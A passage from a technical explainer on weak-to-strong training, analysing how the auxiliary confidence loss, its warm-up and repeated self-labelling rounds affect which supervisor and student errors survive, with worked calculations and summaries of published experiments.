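where α_max is the final weight. Setting this equal to 1 − 0.5/w gives the point after which a weak label can no longer pull the student across the threshold.

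| Weak label w | Limit on α | Share of training completed when α passes the limit, if α rises to 0.75 | The same, if α rises to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.286 | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.444 | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 13.3% | 20.0% |

As α rises, the supervisor's low-confidence labels are the first to stop correcting the student. α rises faster for the largest students, which makes sense if they are more often right when they disagree with the supervisor, but it also leaves the least time to correct their mistakes.

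The student has to cross the threshold before α passes the limit, and the target falls in the meantime. With *w* = 0.9 and a final α of 0.75, the target for a student whose answer is "no" drops from 0.90 at the start to 0.56 after 10% of training. A confident mistake starts further from the threshold than a hesitant one and needs more or larger steps to reach it, so it is more likely to remain uncorrected when α passes the limit.

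The period is even shorter when measured by how often the student has seen each item. Burns and colleagues trained on the language tasks for two epochs, so 11.9% of training is less than a quarter of the first pass. More than three quarters of the items have not yet appeared by then, and when one does, its own weak label can no longer reverse the student's answer. By contrast, Arazo and colleagues introduced the network's own predictions at epoch 105 of 300 in their main comparisons, after the network had trained on every given label about a hundred times.

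### Where the calculation falls short

The locking condition covers only the pull from an item's own label, because the calculation treats each item as if it had its own adjustable score. In a real network, labels on other items can also move the student's answer to this one, in either direction. If an item first appears after the limit has passed, only those other labels could have corrected the student's answer in time.

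The moving threshold also changes the condition. If the threshold is *t*, the hardened prediction can change from 0 to 1 when

α < 1 − t/w

With *w* = 0.9, the limit on α is 0.667 for a threshold of 0.3 and 0.333 for a threshold of 0.6, so an α of 0.5 locks in the mistake only at the higher threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the student's probability can pass the threshold as it rises towards 0.45. The hardened prediction then becomes 1, the target rises to 0.95, and the student goes on to answer "yes".

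But a threshold that splits each batch in half depends on which items are in the batch. An item near the middle of the student's ranking can have a hardened prediction of 1 in one batch and 0 in the next, even if the student's probability hasn't changed. A confident mistake near the bottom of the ranking will have a hardened prediction of 0 in almost any batch. The moving threshold therefore helps most with hesitant mistakes and very little with confident ones.

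The split can also create errors. A random batch of 32 items from balanced data contains exactly 16 true "yes" items only about 14% of the time. If it contains 18, the split hardens the predictions for two of them to "no", even if the student is perfect. On average, about 2.2 of the 32 hardened predictions (7%) would be wrong for this reason alone. These errors would fall on the items nearest the middle of the ranking, and the same items would often get different hardened predictions in another batch.

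*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) chose a low α of 0.2 because of a similar concern. Its batches were small, and the confidence loss could behave randomly and unstably within a single batch. In its experiments with GPT-2 models on a harmlessness dataset, adding the confidence loss improved the student slightly. With this α and a threshold of 0.5, weak labels above 0.625 can still correct the student throughout training.

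### Losses without the same lock

The lock comes from hardening the student's prediction, so one might expect a softer target to avoid it. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tested one. It replaced the hardened prediction with the student's own probability, which turns the second term into a penalty on entropy:

L = (1 − α) CE(f, w) + α H(f)

Here H(f) is the entropy of the student's prediction, which is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Minimising it pushes the student away from 0.5, towards whichever answer it already prefers. This push is weak near 0.5, whereas the hard version pushes firmly towards 0 or 1 there. For a weak label of 0.9, the single-item formula gives no lock at α = 0.5 or 0.75, although at 0.75 the correction nearly stops when the student's probability is between 0.2 and 0.25. For a weak label of 0.7, the formula gives a lock at α = 0.75.

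Burns and colleagues tried another alternative, the product confidence loss. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1:

target = fw / (fw + (1 − f)(1 − w))

If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and the supervisor gives it 0.9, the target is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79. Whenever the supervisor's probability *w* is above 0.5, the target is above the student's current probability, so the weak label always pushes the student toward its own answer and no answer gets locked in. The size of the push depends on how confident both models are. A student at 0.05 with a weak label of 0.6 has a target of only 0.07, so correcting it would take a very long time.

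This also means that enough training on an item with a wrong weak label would change a right answer. In preliminary experiments, the product loss beat ordinary training on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the main confidence loss. When they fine-tuned the whole student, Burns and colleagues also found that entropy penalties generally did worse than the main loss. EleutherAI, using smaller models, found that neither the entropy penalty nor the hardened version was convincingly better than ordinary training. The experiments with larger models fit the idea that locking is useful when the student is usually right, but the losses differ in other ways too, and nobody in these comparisons counted the locked answers.

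### Tests of the mixing weight and the warm-up

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of warm-up length in weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues give one schedule in their description of the loss and do not compare it with others there. They tuned their methods only on models smaller than the full GPT-4 and on 8 of the 22 language datasets.

The code that Burns and colleagues released uses different defaults, with a final α of 0.5 and a warm-up over the first 10% of training. During the warm-up, α equals 0.5 times the fraction of total training completed, so it reaches only 0.05 at the 10% mark and then jumps to 0.5. For α to rise smoothly to 0.5, the code would also have to divide by the warm-up's share of training (0.1), a step it omits, perhaps by accident.

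With a fixed threshold of 0.5, this schedule causes an abrupt change. Any weak label above 0.526 can correct the student just before the jump, but no weak label can just after it. The released code also sets the threshold differently, so that the share of hardened "yes" predictions matches the average weak label in the batch instead of always being half. That should reduce the errors caused by forcing an even split. According to the notes released with the code, its settings differ from the paper's, but it gives qualitatively similar results when the two models differ greatly in size and the user averages over several runs.

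This code needs some warm-up because it sets the weights of the student's final layer to zero, so the untrained student gives every item a probability of exactly 0.5. All the predictions tie, and the rule for ties puts the whole batch in one class. Those self-labels carry no information, but they have no effect at the first step because α is zero.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) comes closest to the missing comparison. It tested final weights (α) of 0.5 and 0.75, with warm-ups over 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data. Under the locking condition, these choices should matter a good deal. For a weak label of 0.9, correction remains possible for 12%, 30% and 59% of training under the three warm-ups when the final α is 0.75, and for 18%, 44% and 89% when it is 0.5. But the main results give only the best outcome from these combinations, so they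 don't show whether a longer warm-up helped.

*Vision Superalignment* (2024) varied α from 0.1 to 0.9 when training strong image models on weak labels. An alternative method, which adjusts the balance between the weak label and the student's prediction for each image, gave steadier results across a wide range of its own main setting. In research on noisy labels, *L2B* (2022) likewise found the method of Reed and colleagues sensitive to its fixed weight. It addresses this by using a small validation set to guide training.

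Arazo and colleagues tested a gradual change from soft to hard self-labels, which resembles a warm-up. With 90% of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, hard self-labels gave a final accuracy of 50.0%, while soft ones hardened gradually until epoch 200 gave 68.7%. With 80% replaced, however, the gradual change did slightly worse than hard self-labels, at 77.8% against 80.5%. Delaying hard self-labels may therefore help most when the network's early predictions are very unreliable, and slightly reduce accuracy when they are better.

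A direct test for weak-to-strong training would keep the final α fixed and change only the length of the warm-up. Using the true labels they have for evaluation, experimenters could count how often a correct weak label fixed the student's error and how often a wrong one overturned its correct answer. If locking matters in practice, a longer warm-up should increase both counts, and the best length would depend on which grows faster.

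## What OpenAI's experiments show about the student's own errors

The single-item calculation shows that a correct weak label can fail to fix a student's mistake, but not how often this happens in real training. The experiments by Burns and colleagues give good evidence that the auxiliary confidence loss stops large students from copying many supervisor errors, but much weaker evidence about how many of the student's own errors it preserves.

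### The main result

The language tests used 22 existing datasets on subjects such as ethics, common-sense reasoning and sentiment. The questions were yes-or-no and balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The weak supervisor trained on half of each dataset and labelled the other half for the student. It also answered the test items, so its answers could be compared with the student's item by item. All the models were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

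With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain training on the weak labels gave a median PGR of about 25%. The confidence loss raised it to nearly 80%. For a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 95%, as in the earlier example, accuracy would rise from about 76% to about 90%.

A result this high limits how much damage the student's own errors can have done. A student with 90% accuracy gets 10 items in 100 wrong, so the supervisor could have avoided at most 10 of the student's mistakes. But on some datasets the loss made little difference or lowered accuracy, which the median doesn't show.

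Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain training, as one would expect if their own answers were little better than the supervisor's. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of items and the two models err independently. When they disagree, a student with 90% accuracy is right 79% of the time, but a student with 72% accuracy is right only 52% of the time. Favouring the second student's answers gains almost nothing, and does harm if its early answers are any less accurate.

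Burns and colleagues also tested the models before any fine-tuning, prompting each one on seven of the tasks with either no examples or five correctly labelled ones. Most sizes did poorly, but with five examples the largest models became competitive with fine-tuned ones on many tasks. So the largest students probably had good answers to reinforce from the start, and the smaller ones didn't. EleutherAI's smaller models fit this pattern, since they showed no convincing gain from the loss. However, the largest students also had a higher final α, which confounds the comparison with smaller ones.

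### Counting own errors from agreement

Agreement is the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Under plain training it was consistently high, often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. In those cases the student must have repeated some of the supervisor's errors, because matching all the supervisor's correct answers would only bring agreement up to the supervisor's accuracy.

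With two possible answers, one can work out how many items the student gets wrong and the supervisor gets right. Call this share *e*, the supervisor's accuracy *s*, the student's accuracy *a* and the agreement *g*. Both *a* and *g* include the items that both models get right, which make up *s* − *e*. The items the supervisor gets wrong, 1 − *s*, each count once, towards *g* if the student is also wrong and towards *a* if it is right. So

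a + g = 2(s − e) + (1 − s)

e = (1 + s − a − g)/2

If the supervisor stays the same, a new training method raises *e* whenever it lowers agreement by more than it raises accuracy. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 items.

| | Plain training | Confidence loss, few own errors | Confidence loss, many own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 700 items the supervisor gets right | 665 | 660 | 625 |
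| Agreement on the 300 items the supervisor gets wrong | 210 | 65 | 30 |
| Student's accuracy | 75.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Overall agreement | 87.5% | 72.5% | 65.5% |
| **Items only the supervisor gets right** | **35** | **40** | **75** |

Both versions of the confidence loss raise accuracy by 14 points and have the same performance gap recovered (PGR). In one, agreement with the supervisor falls by 15 points and the student makes 5 more mistakes that the supervisor would have avoided. In the other, agreement falls by 22 points and the student makes 40 more of these mistakes.

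Burns and colleagues plotted student-supervisor agreement separately for items the supervisor got right and items it got wrong. They report that the confidence loss reduced overall agreement significantly, primarily because the student copied fewer supervisor mistakes, as intended. The word "primarily" leaves room for a smaller fall in agreement on the items the supervisor got right, which would reflect the student's own errors, but their discussion gives no figure for it. Even a small fall would matter, because with a 70% accurate supervisor, a one-point drop in agreement on the items it gets right loses as many correct answers as a 2.3-point drop on the other items would gain.

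In a handful of the most successful settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, so the student fitted the truth better than it fitted its training labels. This is less informative about own errors than it may seem. If *w* is the share of supervisor errors that the student repeats, then

a − g = (1 − s)(1 − 2w)

Agreement is therefore below accuracy exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. The items the supervisor gets right drop out of the formula.

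Even the full split can't perfectly identify the student's own errors. If only the student gets an item wrong, it may still have learned a bad pattern from weak labels on other items. And when both the student and the supervisor are wrong, a copied mistake looks the same as one the student would have made anyway.

Students that agree less with their supervisor don't necessarily perform better. When the researchers added random noise to the weak labels, students imitated the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but their final performance didn't improve.

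### Overfitting to the supervisor

When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then started falling well before it had seen all the training data once. Since no items had been repeated by then, the student was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new items, not memorising repeated ones. Even under plain training, large students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than small students did. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting another model's errors from limited fine-tuning data.

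Stopping training at the best point would avoid some of the damage, but finding that point requires true labels. On the language tasks, stopping there gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when the student best fit the weak labels on held-out items. Those weak labels also contain the supervisor's errors, so a student that has learned to copy those errors scores well on them.

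The confidence loss made the choice of stopping point less important. When the gap between the models was large, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones added about 15 points under plain training but only about 5 with the loss. This is good evidence that the loss reduces overfitting to supervisor errors. It doesn't show that the student's own errors stayed rare, because a student that kept the same wrong answers throughout training would also have a stable accuracy curve and gain little from stopping early.

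### Same accuracy, different errors

To test whether the kind of supervisor error matters, Burns and colleagues made several artificial sets of weak labels by flipping just enough of the true labels to match the accuracy of a real weak model. The second column of the table is interpretation.

| Labels they flipped | What this means for the student |
|---|---|
| Random items | The errors have no pattern to learn |
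| The longest prompts, or the shortest | The errors follow a simple pattern |
| Items where the strong ceiling was least confident | The errors fall where the student probably has the weakest grounds to resist |
| Items where the strong ceiling was most confidently right | The errors contradict what the student could know best |

PGR varied widely between these sets, even though each had the same number of wrong labels. With labels from a real weak model, students often improved early in training and then learned the weak model's errors, and the confidence loss reduced this overfitting. When the flipped labels were on the longest prompts, students overfit much faster. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

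A simpler experiment helps to explain the difference. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a language model computes for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on it. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with random label flips, keeping the accuracy the same, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random flips to the labels of a supervisor the student could reproduce, the student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up close to that supervisor's original accuracy.

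*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) extends this point to choosing among several supervisors. A student filters its supervisors' errors, so the most accurate supervisor is not necessarily the one that teaches it best.

These tests show that the supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how harmful its errors are. They leave the student's own errors largely untested, because they change only the weak labels and not the mistakes the student starts with. The closest they come to testing those mistakes is flipping labels on low-confidence items. Where the ceiling model would have answered wrongly, the flipped label matches its wrong answer, so it may reinforce a mistake the student already tends to make. But some of the flips also contradict right answers, and a single PGR combines the two effects.

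OpenAI's experiments did not vary the student's own mistakes while keeping the weak labels fixed. Researchers could do this by preparing equally accurate students that make different mistakes, training them on identical weak labels with and without the confidence loss, and counting how many of those mistakes survive.

### When the student can read off the weak label

In another test, the researchers made the weak label trivial to copy by putting it in the prompt. After every item, they added a sentence giving the supervisor's answer, such as "I think this is correct", and asked the student for its own answer.

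The average PGR under plain training was 0.002 ± 0.003, so the students performed almost no better than their supervisors. With the confidence loss it was 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. The loss helped on several tasks, but the average is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The warm-up probably explains much of this failure. While α is small, the student is trained mostly on the weak labels and can quickly learn to copy them from the prompt. By the time α is large, the student's hardened prediction often matches the weak label. The supervisor's errors have then become the student's own predictions, and the loss reinforces them like any others. Burns and colleagues did not track individual items through these stages, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the confidence loss works only while the student's predictions contain information that the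 weak labels don't.

OpenAI's researchers regard easy imitation as a serious concern for future systems, because models trained on human text may be very good at predicting human mistakes. The small language models that acted as supervisors in their main tests were harder to imitate, so the 80% result may overstate how well the confidence loss would work with human supervisors.

### Later tests

The original models date from 2023 or earlier, and later experiments with the loss have mostly used much smaller ones. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* found a slight gain with α at 0.2 when GPT-2 models chose the more harmless of two responses, using 4,000 weakly labelled comparisons and three runs per setting. The batches held only 16 items. Forcing an even split on batches of that size would make about 10% of the hardened predictions wrong even for a perfect student,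 compared with 7% in batches of 32. The low α also means that the experiment tested a mild version of the loss.

The paper also proves that the student's error can be lower or higher than the supervisor's by at most a constant times a measure of their disagreement. A student therefore has to disagree with its supervisor to do better, but the same amount of disagreement can also make it worse.

The paper gets a stronger guarantee by swapping the student and supervisor in the loss, which makes the student concentrate on the supervisor's confident predictions. Under certain conditions, the student then beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. One condition is that the student could match the true answers exactly by retraining only its last layer. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a student that lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, which is where persistent errors of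 its own seem most likely.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful measurement of the student's own errors. Goel and colleagues used the confidence loss to train open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion. They did this for 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original language tasks. They also trained each strong model on true labels, as a ceiling, and sorted the test items by whether this ceiling model got them wrong. An item it gets wrong is a reasonable stand-in for one of the student's own errors, since even true labels on other items didn't teach the model to answer it.

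When only the supervisor was wrong, the weak-to-strong students repeated its error on 28.1% of items. When only the ceiling model was wrong, the students made the same mistake as the ceiling model on 57.8% of items, even though their supervisor was right. By this measure, the students' own errors were about twice as persistent as the supervisors' errors.

They were also rarer. The table gives the average accuracies.

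| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Best possible combination of supervisor and ceiling | 89.2% |

If the last row counts an item whenever either model gets it right, the ceiling model alone was right on about 10% of items (89.2 − 79.2) and the supervisor alone was right on about 3% (89.2 − 86.3). On that reading, the students lost roughly 2.8% of all items to supervisor errors and 1.7% to their own errors that the supervisor would have avoided. These are estimates from averages over many tasks, but the students' own errors seem to account for a sizeable part of what they could still have gained.

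Like the student judged too early in the first section's example, these students started out less accurate than their supervisors, but they finished more accurate. The weak labels must therefore have corrected many early mistakes despite the confidence loss. We can't tell from these figures how many more plain training would have corrected, because they cover only students trained with the loss. Goel and colleagues also found that the students fell back on their initial beliefs more often on new items than on items they had trained on. Some of the students' own errors may therefore survive because the correction doesn't generalise, with or without the confidence loss.

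Students gained more when their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's, even after accounting for the difference in accuracy, though the remaining correlation was modest (−0.35). Goel and colleagues found that among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Shared mistakes could therefore become a problem as models improve, because weak labels can't reveal a mistake that both models make.

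Other recent work focuses on the supervisor's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than those trained on true labels, and it aims to learn which weak labels to trust. That should reduce supervisor errors, and it could also reduce the student's own errors if training lets the trusted labels overrule the student. No published study appears to have repeated the original comparison on current large models and counted how many correct weak labels failed to change a student's answer, with and without the confidence loss.

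## Repeated rounds of training on the student's own labels

The confidence loss mixes the student's answers with the weak labels during a single training run. Another approach is to finish training, replace the weak labels with the trained student's answers, and train a new model on them. In the first section's example of 1,000 items, the later student gets 200 wrong, and the supervisor gets 100 of those right. Relabelling removes those 100 correct labels from the training data, but it also removes the 200 supervisor errors that the student avoided, so the share of correct labels rises from 70% to 80%. However, every remaining wrong label is now a mistake that the student made, and a copy of the same model will probably learn it easily.

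### Relabelling with a fresh copy

EleutherAI tried this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the student and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 as the supervisor. The team used 25 language datasets but set aside four on which every model scored almost perfectly. On the other 21, the student outperformed its supervisor. The team then had the student relabel the training items, trained a fresh copy of Llama 3 on the new labels, and repeated the procedure once. The two rounds gave no consistent improvement over the first student.

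A second student that copies the first perfectly is at least as good as the first, which gave some reason to hope that relabelling would limit the damage from overfitting. The guarantee doesn't extend to imperfect copying, which can move the second student closer to the truth or further from it.

By default, each round also used the confidence loss, with α at 0.5. In EleutherAI's tests of ordinary weak-to-strong training, this loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. A paired t-test gave p = .135 and a Wilcoxon test gave p = .079. If the loss made no difference on a typical dataset, results at least this favourable would still occur about 8% to 14% of the time.

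The result looks much stronger if one counts only wins, since 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen by chance only 1.3% of the time. The Wilcoxon test gives a weaker result (p = .079) because it also takes the size of each difference into account. If the other five datasets were all losses, p = .079 implies that the losses have an average rank of about 15 out of 21 by size, compared with about 10 for the wins. The confidence loss seems to have helped a little on many datasets and hurt more on a few. One would expect this from a loss that protects right and wrong answers alike, but five datasets are too few to be sure.

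EleutherAI also estimated where its models would fall on OpenAI's chart of results, and the loss had little effect there either. Another variant trained only on items where the student was unsure, so confident mistakes received no direct correction. This variant was not convincingly better than plain cross-entropy.

### Where endless rounds would lead

EleutherAI suggests that after many rounds, the student might settle on whatever function is most salient to it, meaning easiest for the pretrained model to learn, whether or not that function is related to the task. EleutherAI argues that each student's answers depend on both its labels and its existing leanings, and that these leanings affect the answers again in every round, while information about the task enters only once, through the weak labels.

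In iterated learning, each learner studies data that the previous learner produced. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the main result for ideal Bayesian learners, who combine a prior belief with the evidence they see. After enough generations, the chain produces each hypothesis with the probability that their shared prior gives it, and the original data no longer matter. Repetition therefore moves the labels towards the truth if the prior favours the right rule, and away from it otherwise. The paper notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, but *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports a proof that self-training strengthens prior biases in every round if a language model's learning from its prompt approximates Bayesian inference.

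A few rounds can still help before this happens. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, worked out the errors for linear regression with more parameters than examples. The first model trains on labels with random noise, and each later model trains on fresh inputs labelled by the previous one. Because there are too few examples to determine every parameter, each new model loses part of what the previous one learned, both noise and signal.

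In their simplest case, the signal lies along one direction in which the inputs vary *s* times as much as in any other. With *r*² for the strength of the signal and τ for the number of parameters per example minus 1, the error from forgotten signal after *t* rounds is

r²s(1 − (s/(s + τ))ᵗ⁺¹)²

This grows with every round, while the error from noise shrinks. The table applies their formulas to invented values: *s* = 25, τ = 1, *r*² = 1 and a noise variance of 4.

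| Rounds of self-training | Error from forgotten signal | Error from noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The total is lowest after three rounds. Each fit keeps s/(s + τ) of the signal, which is 96% in the strong direction and 50% in a weak direction, where the inputs vary only 1/25 as much. After the first fit and ten more rounds, 65% remains in the strong direction and about 0.05% in the weak one. These percentages depend on the inputs and not on the labels, so a strong pattern survives whether it is right or wrong. This is close to EleutherAI's point about salience. With more examples than parameters, each model copies the previous one exactly, so more rounds change nothing.

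The noise in this calculation is random. A supervisor error that follows a strong pattern in the inputs would persist for as many rounds as the signal, so the early improvement may be smaller with real weak labels. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020) found a similar progression in a broader class of regression models, where a few rounds can reduce overfitting, further rounds can make the model too simple, and eventually the solution collapses.

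Training on a mix of earlier labels and new predictions should slow this down. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (2021) finds that including the true targets dampens the simplifying effect of repetition. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) studies ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large parameters. It proves that the error never rises from one round to the next if each round uses the best possible mix of the previous labels and the model's own predictions, but this guarantee does not cover a badly chosen mix.

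### A second student that did worse

Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested relabelling on language models that learned several skills at once. Their eight datasets covered arithmetic, planning, science questions and various kinds of reasoning. They used Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and each model supervised the next larger one.

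The first student gave more right answers than its supervisor, but it got some items wrong that the supervisor had labelled correctly. Zhou and colleagues then had the student relabel the data and trained a second version on those labels. With all three pairs of models, the second round introduced more errors than it corrected.

They also compared three sets of training labels. The weak labels produced the best student, the first student's labels produced the worst, and a combination of the two fell in between, so adding the first student's labels to the weak ones did harm. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for ridge regression, because the best mix might give the student's labels little or no weight.

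Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence, arguing that training on labels that already match the student's beliefs makes it more confident in them and narrows the range of its data. They inferred this from the pattern of right and wrong answers, without measuring the student's confidence. Copying errors could produce the same pattern if the second student imitates the first imperfectly and no longer has the weak labels to correct it.

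Their remedy uses the first student's labels to choose among the weak labels, in three steps:

1. *Compare.* The first student relabels the data, which splits the items into those where it agrees with the supervisor and those where it disagrees.
2. *Train a filter.* A reward model learns to give high scores to the answers both models agree on and low scores to the student's answers where they disagree.
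3. *Train in two stages.* A strong model trains on all the weak labels, and then again on the weak labels that the filter accepts.

With the 0.5B supervisor, this raised PGR from about 30% to about 50%. The labels that passed the filter were more accurate than either the full set of weak labels or the student's own labels. Skipping the first stage gave worse results, so the discarded weak labels were still useful early in training. Part of the gain may come from the extra training in the second stage. A control that used a random subset of the weak labels in that stage would show how much.

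The filter can keep a correct weak label that the first student rejected, whereas ordinary relabelling would delete it. But the filter learns to approve answers that both models give, so it is unlikely to catch mistakes they share.

Repeated rounds can also help if the model changes between them. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues had a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for a still larger one, for three rounds. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) compared with training the largest model directly on the smallest one's labels, especially when the gap in size was wide. Each new model could bring knowledge that its teacher lacked, unlike a fresh copy of the same model. They caution that this simple version won't be enough for models much smarter than their supervisors.

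### Confidence and the ranking of answers

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured what Zhou and colleagues had only inferred. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. They repeated this with each updated model, using the same questions, for five rounds in total. They then compared the original and the five fine-tuned models on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions, running the main comparisons three times with different random seeds.

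They separated two properties of a model's confidence. The first is how sure the model is overall, which they call temperature. Dividing all of a model's raw scores by a constant greater than 1, also called a temperature, makes its probabilities less extreme. With two options, a temperature of 2 turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.75. The second property is ranking, whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. They measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

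A model can become more confident in all its answers without getting worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The original model's average confidence was already 96.3%, though only 57.3% of its answers were correct, so its confidence had little room to rise. Sumit and colleagues therefore found the temperature that made the original model's confidence match its accuracy, and applied the same temperature to the later models.

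After five rounds, accuracy was 56.7% and AUROC had moved from 0.711 to 0.704, both close to where they started. But average confidence was now 4.9 percentage points above accuracy. Among the most confident fifth of answers (120 questions), accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, so the number of confident mistakes rose from about 16 to 24. The total number of mistakes rose only from about 256 to 260. Many of the extra confident mistakes may therefore be old errors that moved up the confidence ranking, though the totals aren't enough to tell how many.

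Most of the change was in overall confidence, so a single new temperature could undo most of it. That temperature could be found without true labels, by matching the average entropy of the model's predictions to that of the calibrated original. This brings the stated confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy on average, but it doesn't correct any wrong answers.

### Why the model becomes surer

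Training on its own answers doesn't by itself have to make a model surer. Take the photograph from the first section, for which the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7. Rounding always produces the label "dog" and a push of 0.3 towards it. Suppose the label is instead a random draw from the network's own probabilities. It is then "dog" 70% of the time, with a push of 0.3 towards "dog", and "cat" 30% of the time, with a push of 0.7 the other way. The average push is

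0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

The same holds for a language model with any number of possible answers. If p(y) is the probability of answer *y* and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, then

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the updates cancel on average. Individual draws can still change the model, but not in a consistent direction. Any steady rise in confidence must come from a difference between this idealized case and the actual training loop. Sumit and colleagues identified two such differences.

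Their loop trained on each answer twice. The first pass used an answer sampled from the model's current probabilities and made that answer more likely. The second pass reused the same answer instead of sampling a new one. With enough passes, the model would give that answer with near certainty, however unsure it was at the start.

The loop also excluded unlikely words. At each step, the model sampled only from the smallest set of most probable tokens (words or parts of words) with a combined probability of at least 0.95. If one token reached 0.95 alone, the model always chose it. This is a milder form of rounding, and it is self-reinforcing. The original model had only one token to choose from at 73% of steps, which rose to 90% after five rounds.

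Under the standard loop, the average entropy of the generated answers fell by 60% over four rounds, with 79.5% kept per round. The model kept 85.6% per round when it could sample any token, and 94.4% when it trained on each answer only once. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, as the calculation predicts, though this test had a single seed. Training twice on a random half of the answers took the same number of steps as one pass over all of them but kept only 88.1%, so the loss of entropy depended on repetition as well as the amount of training.

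Training for too long between rounds of pseudo-labelling can also reduce accuracy. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) compared 3, 10 and 50 epochs of training between rounds. With 50 epochs, label quality collapsed. In one test of detecting emphasis in speech, the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from about 0.45 to about 0.24. Ten epochs gave the most consistent results.

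In the confidence loss, too, the pushes don't cancel, because its hardened predictions are not random draws.

### What the remedies changed

Sumit and colleagues changed one part of the loop at a time. In the table, drift is average confidence minus accuracy after five rounds, in percentage points, using the original model's temperature.

| Training method | Drift | AUROC | Accuracy of the most confident fifth |
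|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.711 | 86.7% |
| Standard loop | +4.9 | 0.704 | 80.0% |
| One pass over each answer | −1.7 | 0.727 | 84.4% |
| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 | 90.8% |
| Half reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 | 88.1% |
| Random half of the answers | −0.3 | 0.721 | 81.7% |
| More confident half of the answers (one seed) | +4.6 | 0.725 | not reported |

*Reference answers.* Replacing half of the model's answers with the datasets' reference answers is a standard defence against model collapse, in which repeated self-training narrows a model's output and eventually damages it. Here it stopped confidence from growing but lowered it too far, to 19 points below the accuracy of 56.9%, probably because the reference answers often contradicted what the model would have said. The model didn't become noticeably more accurate on other questions, and the difference in AUROC from the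 standard loop could easily be chance.

*Focal loss* multiplies the usual loss on each token by (1 − p)^γ, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. With γ = 2, a token at 0.9 counts for 1% of its normal loss and a token at 0.5 for 25%, so training concentrates on tokens the model is unsure of. The model became better at ranking its answers, but its confidence fell 13.2 points below its accuracy. Adjusting the temperature without labels removed most of that gap and kept the better ranking. Three seeds were too few to tell whether focal loss had a special benefit or simply made the model fit its own answers less.

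Training on only the more confident half of the answers led to 4.6 points of overconfidence, compared with almost none for a random half. It also made entropy fall faster. Selecting by confidence trains the model on the answers it is already surest of, whether they are right or wrong. Sumit and colleagues treat the result as a warning, because it comes from one seed and one selection rule.

Huang (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that language models also became steadily more overconfident when they repeatedly revised their own outputs. Recalibrating in every round worked better than recalibrating only before or after the revisions.

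### New errors or more certainty in old ones

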